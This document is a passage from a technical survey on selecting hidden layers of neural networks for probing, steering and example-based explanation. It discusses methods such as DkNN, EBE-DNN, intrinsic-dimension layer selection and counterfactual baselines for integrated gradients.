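| Lowest error | Layer 8 | Layer 7 |
| Earliest within 1 point of the lowest error | Layer 8 | Layer 4 |
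| Earliest within 5 points of the lowest error | Layer 7 | Layer 3 |
| Last layer that lowers the error by at least 2 points | Layer 8 | Layer 4 |
| Last layer that lowers the error by at least 4 points | Layer 6 | Layer 3 |

In the levelling network, layer 7 has the lowest error rate, but its lead is small enough to be due to chance. If the test contains 1,000 pictures, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so layer 5 or layer 8 could easily come first on another 1,000 pictures.

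Comparing layers picture by picture is more precise, because the layers classify the same pictures and share many mistakes. Layer 4 gets 106 pictures wrong and layer 7 gets 100 wrong. Suppose both layers get the same 90 pictures wrong. Then 16 pictures are misclassified only by layer 4 and 10 only by layer 7. The difference is 6 pictures, with a standard error of about 5 (the square root of 26), so layer 7 has no clear advantage. A sensible tolerance is at least as large as this standard error.

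Schilling and colleagues' rule of thumb for deciding how deep a network should be is to choose the last layer at which the GDV still falls rapidly. The rule can also help choose a layer within a trained network, since in their CIFAR-10 experiments a given layer had about the same GDV whatever the network's total depth. In their 15-layer networks, the rule gives layer 5 for MNIST, layer 7 for Fashion-MNIST and layer 10 for CIFAR-10.

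On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the GDV levels off after that point, so stopping there loses little. On CIFAR-10, it keeps falling slowly, and later layers still separate the classes somewhat better. The rule also doesn't specify how fast the GDV must fall to count as rapid, and the last two rows of the second table show that this choice can shift the selected layer by two. The rule can also fail to select any layer, as with the ResNet-50 that Schilling and colleagues tested on Caltech-101, where the GDV never fell rapidly.

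### When the last hidden layer is best

Minimizing the training loss pushes a network to make its training classes linearly separable at the last hidden layer, but not to keep other distinctions. That layer should therefore be the most discriminative when the labels of interest match the training labels. In the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio probed, for example, the error on ImageNet classes was lowest at the last block.

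In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) used DeiT, a 12-layer image transformer trained on the ImageNet classes, to classify seven other datasets. For each dataset, they compared a linear classifier that used only the last layer with one that used three layers that a selection method had picked using that dataset's labels.

| Dataset | Last layer | Three selected layers |
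|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Stanford Dogs | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| DTD (textures) | 58.2% | 67.0% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 65.5% | 76.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 38.9% | 58.0% |

The last layer is more accurate than the selected layers on only two datasets, and both take their pictures and classes from ImageNet. DeiT may have been trained on some of the test pictures. On car models, which ImageNet's classes hardly distinguish, the selected layers are 19 points more accurate. They also give the classifier three times as many inputs, so the table does not show how well any single intermediate layer would have done.

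The last layer can also be the most discriminative for classes that a network has never seen, if the network learned to perform the same kind of task. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, studied TabPFN-3, a transformer for tables. It receives labeled and unlabeled rows and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Its training therefore prepares it for new classes.

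Gong and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each layer of a 24-layer model on 72 classification tasks. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% at the third layer to 85.6% at the last. If a loss of up to 4 points is acceptable, the third layer would be good enough.

Class separation appears later in the network when it is measured with class centres. On 105 datasets with more than two classes, Gong and colleagues measured how much more similar each row was to its closest class centre than to the second closest. This margin stayed small through the early and middle layers and widened mostly near the output. A fitted classifier can use most of the class information from the earliest layers, but a late layer is much better for comparing rows by similarity.

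Inputs also differ greatly in how many layers they need, which average accuracy does not show. Gong and colleagues applied the model's own output stage at every layer and found that the predicted class of 72% of the rows had settled by the tenth. Later layers helped most with ambiguous rows, whose neighbours from another class were about as close as those from their own. A layer that is adequate on average may therefore be a poor choice for studying difficult cases.

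### When an intermediate layer is best

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is rarely the label that researchers want to read from it. Oscar Skean and colleagues compared the layers of transformers and state-space models (which process a sequence through a running summary) for both language and images in *Layer by Layer* (2025). According to Pinto's summary in *Unlocking Chemical Insights* (2025), intermediate layers outperformed the last one by up to 16% across 32 tasks, and the most useful representations tended to appear about midway through the model. The 16% is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical gain.

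The best depth can vary widely within one model. In *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Civale, Semeraro and colleagues (2026) tested two networks trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells. The larger, Tahoe-X1, has 24 layers. They first checked whether a layer's representations put developing blood cells in the right order. They then switched off single genes in immune cells called T cells and checked whether genes with similar effects had similar average representations. They ran this second test on cells at rest and 8 and 48 hours after activation.

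All scores are rank correlations with a biological reference, so they measure something broader than class separation. The last column applies a tolerance of 0.02 to the published scores.

| Test on Tahoe-X1 | Best layer | Score there | Score at last layer | Earliest layer within 0.02 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of development | 16 | 0.763 | 0.584 | 16 |
| Gene effects, resting cells | 1 | 0.368 | 0.311 | 1 |
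| Gene effects, after 8 hours | 4 | 0.444 | 0.437 | 1 |
| Gene effects, after 48 hours | 23 | 0.536 | 0.535 | 8 |

The first row contains the paper's headline gain of 31%. The peak there is sharp, with the adjacent layers scoring at least 0.06 lower. Civale and colleagues also emphasize that the best layer for gene effects moves from one end of the network to the other as the cells become active. With the tolerance, it moves only from layer 1 to layer 8, because after 48 hours the scores rise over the first few layers and stay within 0.02 of the peak from layer 8 onwards. The choice of layer matters less for activated cells, where the last layer scores almost as high as the best one, than for resting cells, where it scores 0.057 below the first.

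Civale and colleagues used one dataset for each test, and the cells for the gene effects came from a single donor. They chose the best layers on the same data they used to report their results. In the smaller network, scFoundation, the eleventh of 12 layers was best for the order of development. It scored 0.594, compared with 0.524 for the last layer. A rule such as "use the layer at 60% of the depth" would therefore not carry over even to another network of the same kind.

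Batra and colleagues suggest that some of these differences come from the training data, and that larger, more varied datasets lead to useful information in earlier layers. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, fits this idea. For car models, their method picked its fifth, sixth and seventh layers. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, but for the same task the method picked the eighth and last two of its 12 layers. The networks also differ in their training objectives, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

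### The best of many layers looks better than it is

Suppose all 12 layers of a network have a true accuracy of 80%, and someone tests each on 400 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 12 results would be about 83.3% on average, although no layer is better than any other. In practice, layers misclassify many of the same examples, which reduces this upward bias but does not remove it.

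Pinto measured how much the choice of layer can matter by testing five pretrained networks for molecules on 22 drug development tasks, such as predicting toxicity. In 81% of the 110 network-task combinations, an earlier layer scored higher than the last one, and the average improvement was 5.4%. Pinto appears to have picked the best layer by its score on the test data.

The five networks have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers. If chance alone ranked the layers of each network, the last of 12 layers would come first only one time in 12. Averaged over the five networks, at least one earlier layer would beat the last one 84% of the time. The 81% is therefore no evidence that earlier layers are better.

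The largest gain was 28.6%, which might be evidence of a real improvement, but only data not used to choose the layer could show how much of it is real. Pinto also found larger gains in the two deepest networks (7.9% and 6.7%) than in the shallowest (3.7%). Deeper networks may have better intermediate layers, but they also have more layers to choose from, so one is more likely to look better by chance.

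*EMOTION2SKILL* shows one way to keep the choice of layer separate from the final test. Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026) look for directions in a language model's activations that correspond to emotions. For each model, they choose the layer where these directions most accurately classify labelled text in a validation set. They then measure the benefit on different tasks, such as online shopping and household chores in a simulated environment.

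When labelled data are too scarce to split into three separate parts, one can divide them into five and hold out one part at a time for testing, using the other four to fit the classifiers and choose the layer. After five rounds, each example has been used for testing once. If the chosen layer varies widely between rounds, the exact choice probably matters little or there are too few data to identify the best layer.

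Other choices multiply the number of candidates. Trying 24 layers with two kinds of pooling and three classifiers means comparing 144 combinations, and none of these comparisons must use the final test data.

### Choosing a layer with few or no labels

Several criteria are meant to identify a good layer without training a full classifier on each one, and some need no labels. Wang and colleagues compared seven of them for detecting false answers. They froze two language models with 32 layers each, recorded the activations at the last token of each answer, and trained a small neural network at every layer to separate correct answers from false ones. They then used each criterion to pick a layer.

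They measured the probability that the classifier puts a random false answer and a random correct answer in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets. The last column gives the average gap in score, across both models, from the best layer that any of the seven criteria found on each dataset. The true best layer may score higher, so these gaps are lower limits.

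| Criterion | Picks the layer with | Assumes that | Needs labels | Llama | Mistral | Distance from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | the most directions in use | varied representations hold more meaning | No | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.080 |
| Curvature | the straightest path from token to token | good layers compress redundant detail | No | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.021 |
| Validation loss | the lowest loss on held-out answers | a short test predicts the final result | Yes | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.008 |
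| Relative gradient norm | the largest gradient relative to the weights | large gradients mean efficient learning | Yes | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.063 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | the most consistent gradients | consistent gradients mean relevant features | Yes | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.120 |
| Intrinsic dimension | the highest value | complex representations hold more information | No | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.047 |
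| First effective peak of intrinsic dimension | the first lasting peak | the first peak reflects meaning, later ones wording | No | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.004 |

Some of these assumptions are weak. RankMe relies on points being easier to separate linearly when they spread over more directions, but that holds for any labels, including random ones. A large gradient can mean that a layer contains much that a classifier can learn, or only that the classifier still fits badly. Earlier work by Skean and colleagues found that curvature correlates strongly with performance on other tasks, yet on Llama, choosing by curvature gave clearly worse layers than choosing by validation loss. A criterion can correlate strongly with performance across layers and still fail to identify the best one.

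Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. A curved sheet of points in a space of 4,000 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Wang and colleagues estimate it from each point's two nearest neighbours. Let $\mu$ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, then

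$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d} \qquad (x \ge 1)$$

When $d=1$, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. This proportion falls to a quarter when $d=2$ and to about one in 1,000 when $d=10$, so we can estimate $d$ from the observed ratios without labels.

In the language models, intrinsic dimension usually peaks in the middle layers and often rises again to a higher peak near the output. Suppose the values at seven successive layers are 8, 12, 15, 13, 11, 12 and 18. The highest value is at layer 7, but the first peak is at layer 3. Wang and colleagues choose the first peak, unless the values after it keep rising over the next seven layers and end up higher than that peak.

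On the question-answering data, this rule and validation loss performed almost equally for Llama (0.7253 and 0.7250), and the rule did slightly better for Mistral. On summaries, the rule did better for both models, with 0.608 against 0.591 for Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 for Mistral. The rule can still miss a good layer, as it did on Llama's trivia answers, where its choice reached 0.752 and the layer with the lowest validation loss reached 0.786.

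The rule also took less time than validation loss (10 seconds rather than 30 for all 32 layers), but both times are negligible. It saves few labels here, because training the detector requires labelled answers anyway. Such criteria would be more useful when labels for the final task are unavailable, for example when searching a collection of unlabelled pictures. Wang and colleagues tested only language models on one kind of task, so it is unclear whether the first peak would also indicate a good layer in an image classifier.

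### Two criteria that rank layers in opposite orders

Two reasonable criteria can rank the same representations in exactly opposite orders. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) prove such a case in *TOPOSTEER*, a study of steering, which means adding a vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between paired inputs, where one input in each pair shows the wanted behaviour and the other does not.

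Suppose the average displacement stays fixed while the individual examples vary more or less around it, by a factor $\sigma$. One criterion, discriminability, is the share of scatter along the steering direction that lies between the classes. With between-class scatter $B$ and within-class scatter $W$ at $\sigma=1$, it equals

$$D(\sigma) = \frac{B}{B+\sigma^2 W}$$

The other criterion is the total length $T$ of the shortest network of lines that connects all the displacements. Moving the whole cloud leaves this length unchanged, and enlarging the cloud by a factor $\sigma$ multiplies it by $\sigma$:

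$$T(\sigma) = \sigma\,T(1)$$

As $\sigma$ grows, $D$ always falls and $T$ always rises. With $B=W=1$ and $T(1)=10$, a layer with $\sigma=0.5$ has a discriminability of 0.8 and a length of 5, while a layer with $\sigma=2$ has 0.2 and 20. The layer with compact classes is better by the first criterion, and the one with varied examples is better by the second.

The theorem compares versions of a single layer that differ only in $\sigma$. Real layers differ in other ways too, so the two criteria sometimes agree. The theorem also doesn't establish which criterion is better for steering.

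Nguyen and colleagues tested this on five language models and six personality traits. Their results show that the most discriminative layer is not always the best place to intervene. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding the vector at that layer lowered the average probability of the wanted answer from 64.3% to 61.1%, while adding it at a random layer lowered it only to 63.9%. In Llama-3B, the most discriminative layer raised the probability from 66.7% to 72.8%, the same as the layer chosen by length.

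The evidence for length is mixed as well. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method beat LayerNavigator, an earlier method that combines discriminability with a second term, in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied with it in one. That count uses the better of two versions of their method in each comparison. The main version alone won seven, tied one and lost seven.

### Combining layers

Instead of choosing one layer, one can join the representations of several and train a classifier on the result. Batra and colleagues propose a way to pick the layers, called LOES. It begins by fitting a regularized linear model to each layer and taking the one that predicts the labels best, with a preference for layers that use their directions evenly. It then removes from the remaining layers whatever the chosen one already contains, and scores them on the errors that are left:

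$$\text{score} = \text{error} + \alpha\,(1-\text{evenness}) + \gamma\,\text{overlap} - \eta\,\text{spread}$$

Lower scores are better. Overlap is a layer's similarity to the layers already chosen, spread measures how far apart the class means are, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are fixed weights. The method keeps choosing layers this way until it has three or four.

Much of the benefit may come simply from using several layers. The table shows accuracy with ModernBERT, a 22-layer language model, on sorting voice assistant requests by topic.

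| Layers given to the classifier | Accuracy | Time to select |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 78.1% | none |
| Four random layers | 93.9% | none |
| Four layers chosen by LOES | 94.5% | 5 seconds |
| Four layers with the most accurate individual probes | 94.6% | 840 seconds |

Random layers give 96% of the improvement that LOES gives. The table leaves out the best single layer, so it does not show whether combining layers works better than using that layer alone.

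The selection made more difference for DINOv2 on car models. The last layer reached 49.4%, the last three together 50.1% and the three selected layers 60.1%. Surprisingly, this ten-point gain over the last three layers came from replacing only the tenth layer with the eighth.

Comparing examples is harder when layers are joined, because the layer with the largest activations dominates the distances, just as brightness did in the earlier example of circles and squares. Rescaling the layers would fix this, but the choice of scales would affect which pictures count as similar.

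## Training examples as references for explaining a decision

One way to explain a classification is to find the training examples whose representations at a chosen layer are closest to that of the new input. If a network classifies a photograph as a car, the closest examples might be other blue cars seen from the front. Some methods search a single layer, while others search every layer and check whether the results agree. Feature-attribution methods instead use a baseline input, such as a black picture, as their reference and measure how much each pixel contributes relative to it.

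### Patients with similar hidden activations

The idea comes from medicine. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed using a trained model as a distance measure to find past cases similar to a new one. Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia, according to Keane and Kenny (2019) in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. Caruana's group compared a new patient's hidden-layer activations with those of every patient in the training data, and presented the most similar patients as the explanation. They gave no detailed results on how well this worked.

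Later methods follow the same steps:

1. Run every training example through the trained network, and store its label and its representation at the chosen layer.
2. Run the new input through the network and record its representation at the same layer.
3. Calculate the distance from this representation to each stored one.
4. Show the closest training examples with their labels.

The network doesn't change, but the stored representations can take up a lot of space. At four bytes per number, storing the output of LeNet's first convolution for the 60,000 training pictures of Fashion-MNIST would take about 1.1 GB, while storing the output of its penultimate layer would take only about 20 MB.

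Distances between hidden activations depend on the model, while distances between the original records do not. Suppose each record contains a severity score and the hour of admission. A new patient has a severity of 8 and arrived at hour 2. Past patient A had a severity of 8 and arrived at hour 20, and past patient B had a severity of 3 and arrived at hour 2. In the original records, B is closer to the new patient, at a distance of 5 compared with 18 for A. If the network's hidden activations depend only on severity, A's activations are identical to the new patient's despite the difference in hour.

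A group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology found another solution at about the same time. They kept the original records but weighted each feature by its effect on the network. In one version, they set a feature to zero, measured how much the prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training set. The hour of admission would get a weight near zero. This works for tables, where a column always means the same thing. Because a single pixel of a photograph has no fixed meaning, later work on pictures mostly compares hidden representations.

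Training labels can also reveal the cause of a mistake. Keane and Kenny show a handwritten 6 that a network classified as a 0. The closest training examples also looked like 6s but were labeled 0, so the network had probably learned the mistake from wrong labels.

### Distances and numbers of neighbours

Caruana and colleagues used Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Many later methods use cosine similarity instead, which compares only the directions of two representations $h$ and $t$:

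$$\cos(h,t) = \frac{h^\top t}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can select different examples. Suppose a new input is at (1, 1) and two training examples are at (3, 3) and (1, 0). The second example is closer by Euclidean distance, at 1 compared with 2.83, but the first has the higher cosine similarity, at 1 compared with 0.71, because it lies in exactly the same direction as the input. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a representation, so it is useful when that length carries little meaning. Subtracting the average activation from every representation moves the origin, which can change which examples are closest by cosine similarity but not by Euclidean distance.

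Both measures include differences that have no effect on the classification. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) describe COLE, a method that compares how much each feature contributes to the output instead of comparing the features themselves. In the toy layer of coloured shapes, where the final classifier ignores colour, red and blue circles would then be equally close to a new red circle. The result depends on how well COLE estimates the contributions, and Poché and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether such estimates reflect what happens inside a network.

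Large medical scans require a faster comparison, because a network that processes them can have hundreds of thousands of units. Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020), in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, reduce each unit's activation to two bits. For every class, they fit two bell curves to the unit's activations on training scans of that class. Each bit records whether a new scan's activation lies near the centre of one of the curves. If the curves are centred at 0 and 5, an activation of 0.1 might give the code 10, 5.1 the code 01, and 2.5 the code 00. The distance between two scans is the number of bits in which their codes differ.

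This code depends on the scale of the activations because Stano and colleagues count a value as near if it lies within one variance of the centre, instead of one standard deviation. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies their distances from the centre by 10 but the variance by 100, so values that were outside the range can fall inside it even though their relative positions are the same.

The best number of neighbours depends on what they are used for. A single neighbour is easy to inspect, but it may be an outlier or have the wrong label. Using 75 neighbours gives a stable count of the labels near the input, but that is more than most people would want to inspect.

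### Searching every layer with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

The network that Caruana and colleagues used had only one hidden layer, so they didn't have to choose between layers. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the choice in deeper networks by searching all of them. Their method, DkNN, finds the $k$ closest training examples at each layer and counts how many have a different label from the one under consideration. If $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$, the disagreement of input $x$ with label $j$ is

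$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{\,i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \ne j\,\}\right|$$

Suppose a network has three layers and the method finds five neighbours at each.

| Layer | Neighbours labelled cat | Neighbours labelled dog | Disagreement with cat | Disagreement with dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

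Cat has less disagreement than dog, but the number 4 doesn't show whether this is unusual. Early layers often mix the classes, so even an ordinary cat may have some neighbours with other labels. DkNN therefore compares the result with a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training. It calculates each calibration example's disagreement with its own correct label and collects the results in a set $A$. For every candidate label, it then finds the share of calibration examples with at least as much disagreement:

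$$p_j(x) = \frac{\left|\{\,\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\,\}\right|}{|A|}$$

Let the disagreements of ten calibration examples be 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. Three of them are at least 4, so $p$ is 0.3 for cat. None is as high as 11, so $p$ is 0 for dog. The method predicts the label with the highest value, which is cat, and reports two numbers:

- Credibility is the highest value, here 0.3. It measures how well the training examples support the prediction.
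- Confidence is one minus the second-highest value, here 1. It measures how poorly they support every other label.

Confidence can be high even when the prediction has no support. If the neighbours at every layer had many different labels, $p$ could be 0 for all classes, which would make credibility 0 and confidence 1. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence for most inputs, so they focused on credibility.

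In the example, a credibility of 0.3 means that 30% of the calibration examples fitted their correct labels no better than this picture fits "cat". It is not the probability that the picture shows a cat, which could still be close to 1 because the other labels have even less support. Papernot and McDaniel nevertheless tested whether credibility matched accuracy, and found that the network's softmax probabilities matched it more closely.

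They applied DkNN to convolutional networks for three datasets, with 75 neighbours per layer and 750 or 850 calibration examples. To find the neighbours quickly, they used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to group similar vectors together so that only a small part of the training set needs checking. DkNN was about as accurate as the original networks, scoring 99.1% against their 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs.

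Credibility was more useful for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The table gives the average credibility for pictures from other datasets and for ordinary test pictures rotated by 45 degrees. Low values are better because the training examples provide little support for classifying these inputs.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar input | Average credibility | Average softmax probability |
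|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Searching every layer can also show where a classification goes wrong. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. In DkNN, the early layers often still place an adversarial image near training examples of its correct class, while later layers move it towards the wrong one. Two attacks on the digit network each lowered the original network's accuracy to 0.7%. DkNN's accuracy was 94.4% under one attack but only 16.8% under the other.

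An attacker who knows about DkNN can target the early layers too. Papernot and McDaniel altered each picture until its first-layer representation resembled that of a picture from another class, which fooled DkNN on 19.6% of the digits and 70% of the house numbers. They argue that many of the altered pictures had also become ambiguous to people, but on the house numbers, the neighbours did not reliably expose the attack.

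DkNN gives every layer the same weight. If the neighbours at an early layer were random, with ten equally common classes, that layer would add an average of 67.5 disagreements to every label's total when $k$ is 75. Calibration accounts for the higher total, since ordinary examples have it too, but the random variation still makes the result less precise.

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a known mistake. A ResNet had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had linked the mistake to his skin colour. Of the ten closest basketball pictures at the last hidden layer, seven showed Black players and three showed white ones. Many also had a ball in the air that looked like the football. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the closest examples showed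 white tennis players, often in white clothes against green lawns.

The cropping is stronger evidence about the ball than the neighbours are, because it changed the input and the prediction changed with it. The neighbours could only help in choosing what to test. They also all came from the predicted class, so they could not show whether pictures from another class were closer.

### One layer at a time with EBE-DNN

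*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method called EBE-DNN. It runs a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier on the representations at one layer of a trained network, with a chosen distance measure, and returns the predicted label and the $k$ training examples that determined it.

Each neighbour has a weight of $1/k$, and every other training example has a weight of zero. If eight of ten neighbours are cars and two are trucks, the result is 0.8 for car and 0.2 for truck. These weights fully explain the neighbours' vote, but they explain the network's own decision only to the extent that it agrees with the vote. Equal accuracy does not guarantee agreement, since two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of pictures.

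Dong and colleagues tested the method on ResNet18, a small residual network, after training it separately on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They repeated the search with cosine similarity at each of the network's 20 convolutional layers.

| Dataset | Accuracy of EBE-DNN compared with ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Higher at every layer except one; highest in the middle layers |
| Fashion-MNIST | Higher at some layers; highest in the middle layers |
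| CIFAR-10 | About equal at layers 16 and 19; much lower at layer 15 |

The number of neighbours mattered much less than the choice of layer. Dong and colleagues recommend ten neighbours as a compromise between accuracy and ease of inspection. They compared the layers on the test pictures, so some of the best layers' advantage may be due to chance.

The middle layers' advantage on the two simpler datasets has two plausible explanations. A nearest-neighbour classifier can use differently shaped clusters at any layer, while the final linear classifier uses only the last hidden layer. Pictures of digits and clothes also have plain backgrounds, so irrelevant detail probably distorts the distances less than it does in photographs.

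The drop at layer 15 may come from the skip connections. In a standard ResNet18 with this numbering, the network adds the output of layer 15 to a copy of the block's input before passing the sum to layer 16. A search at layer 15 alone would therefore miss whatever the skip connection carries. Layers 16 and 19 both receive complete sums, which could help explain why they work better. Dong and colleagues instead suggest that the representations at layer 15 generalize across classes. Repeating the search on the sum would help distinguish the two explanations.

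The layer numbers also don't exactly follow depth. Layers 8, 13 and 18 are on the skip connections, so layer 18 runs in parallel with layers 16 and 17 instead of after them.

To show how the retrieved examples change, Dong and colleagues searched for neighbours of a blue car on a white background:

- In the first layers, the neighbours share its blue and white colours and smooth surfaces, but often not its structure.
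- In middle layers such as 7, 9 and 14, they increasingly have a similar bonnet, headlights and visible tyres. At layer 14, six of the ten are still blue.
- At layer 15, several come from other classes.
- In the last layers, most are cars or similar vehicles, but some look quite different from the original.

This pattern fits the tightening of classes in late layers. If all cars had the same representation, every car in the training set would be equally close to the new one, and the choice of the first ten would be arbitrary. In practice, small differences determine the order, but they may have little to do with what a person would call similar. A layer that separates the classes very well can therefore be poorly suited to finding a car that resembles the one in the picture.

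Dong and colleagues go further and treat shared properties as clues to why the network chose a class. For a picture of a cat, the neighbours at layer 14 mostly had white fur around the mouth or chest, round faces and triangular ears. But most cats have triangular ears, so ten random cats might have shown the same pattern. Similarly, finding six blue cars among ten neighbours means little unless we know what share of the cars in the training set are blue. Comparing the neighbours with random examples of the same class would show which properties are unusually common among the neighbours, but not whether the network used those properties.

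### Means, prototypes and examples of another class

Cunningham and Nugent (2009) argue in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that one should choose examples for their usefulness as explanations, since the closest example may not help a person who doesn't understand why it is relevant.

Suppose a network estimates from the number of drinks whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit, and classifies a person who had six drinks as over it. The training data contain people who were over the limit after 4, 7 and 12 drinks, and people who were under it after 1 and 3. If the network classified all of them correctly, several could serve as references:

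- The nearest neighbour had 7 drinks and was over the limit, which is weak support because that person drank more.
- An *a fortiori* example, meaning one that makes the conclusion even more convincing, is the person who was over the limit after only 4 drinks.
- The nearest unlike neighbour, the closest example that the network puts in another class, had 3 drinks. It gives a rough idea of how much would have to change for a different result.

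Poché and colleagues call an example of another class a counterfactual and one that is different but has the same result a semi-factual. For a new input $x$ and a distance $d$, they define them as

$$\text{counterfactual} = \arg\min_{t\,:\,\hat y(t)\ne \hat y(x)} d(x,t), \qquad \text{semi-factual} = \arg\max_{t\,:\,\hat y(t)= \hat y(x)} d(x,t)$$

where $t$ is a training example and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The second formula would select the person with 12 drinks, who is farthest away but on the wrong side to be a strong argument. To find the person with 4 drinks, one also has to require that the example lie between the input and the class boundary.

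A reference can also represent a whole class. At a given layer, the distances from the input to the class means show which class it resembles most on average. The mean is a point in the layer and can't be shown to a reader directly, so an explanation has to show something else, such as the training example closest to the mean. If a class has two separate groups, such as cars seen from the front and from the side, the mean may lie between them and resemble neither.

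Prototypes solve part of this problem by representing a class with several examples, such as one for each view. But Poché and colleagues note that most methods select prototypes without using the model. A prototype chosen that way is typical of the data, but not necessarily of how the network represents them.

### The baseline input of a feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a network's output among the features of an input, such as the pixels of a picture. It needs a baseline because a contribution is always measured relative to a reference. If $F$ is the score for a class, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline, the contributions should add up to $F(x)-F(x')$.

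Integrated gradients is a common method for this. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the effect of small changes in each feature along the way. The contribution of feature $i$ is

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A simple function shows why the whole path matters. Let the score rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives a contribution of 0. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients averages the slope over the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

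The baseline affects which features get credit. Suppose a score is $2a+3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of two pixels and both equal 1. With a black baseline of (0, 0), their contributions are 2 and 3. With a baseline of (1, 0), they are 0 and 3, because $a$ no longer differs from the baseline. For the same reason, a black pixel always contributes zero against a black baseline, even if its darkness is important for recognizing a black cat.

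### A picture of another class as the baseline

In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) use a counterfactual picture as the reference to explain why a network chose one class over a similar one, because a black picture is a poor reference for this. For every pair of classes, they train a cycle-GAN, a network that can turn pictures of one class into realistic pictures of the other while changing little else. They keep a result only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8. Pixels that are the same in both pictures get an attribution of zero.

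To test an attribution, they copy its highest-scoring pixels from the original picture into the counterfactual and see how far the classifier returns to the original class. They repeat this with larger and larger areas and combine the results into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means a small area is enough to change the classification.

Two of the four datasets consist of artificial pictures. In the first, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even, and in the second, on which of three shapes is missing. The other two datasets contain handwritten digits and microscope pictures of fruit fly synapses. Each synapse is labeled with the chemical it releases, which the network can often identify from the pictures but human experts can't.

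| Method | Digits | Synapses | Odd or even triangles | Missing shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, standard baseline | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Pixel difference between the two pictures | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The counterfactual improves integrated gradients on every dataset, but on three of them, subtracting one picture from the other works at least as well and doesn't use the classifier. Combining the counterfactual with integrated gradients clearly helps only on the synapse data. The test also favours methods that use the counterfactual, because copying pixels has no effect where the two pictures are identical.

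The need to generate pictures limits where this approach can work. It needs one cycle-GAN for every pair of classes, so ten classes require 45 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would require 499,500. Eckstein and colleagues also discard pictures that the cycle-GAN fails to convert, and they expect it to fail on pairs of very different classes, such as mice and trees.

Using a real training image from another class as the reference would avoid the need for a generator. But two photographs rarely line up, so comparing them pixel by pixel would also attribute the classifier's decision to differences in position and background.

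### Attributing a decision to different layers

A baseline can also be used at a hidden layer. The layer splits the network into $f_1$, the part before it, and $f_2$, the part after it, and the output is divided among the layer's activations instead of the pixels. In a convolutional layer, summing the contributions of all feature maps at each position gives a heatmap of the picture.

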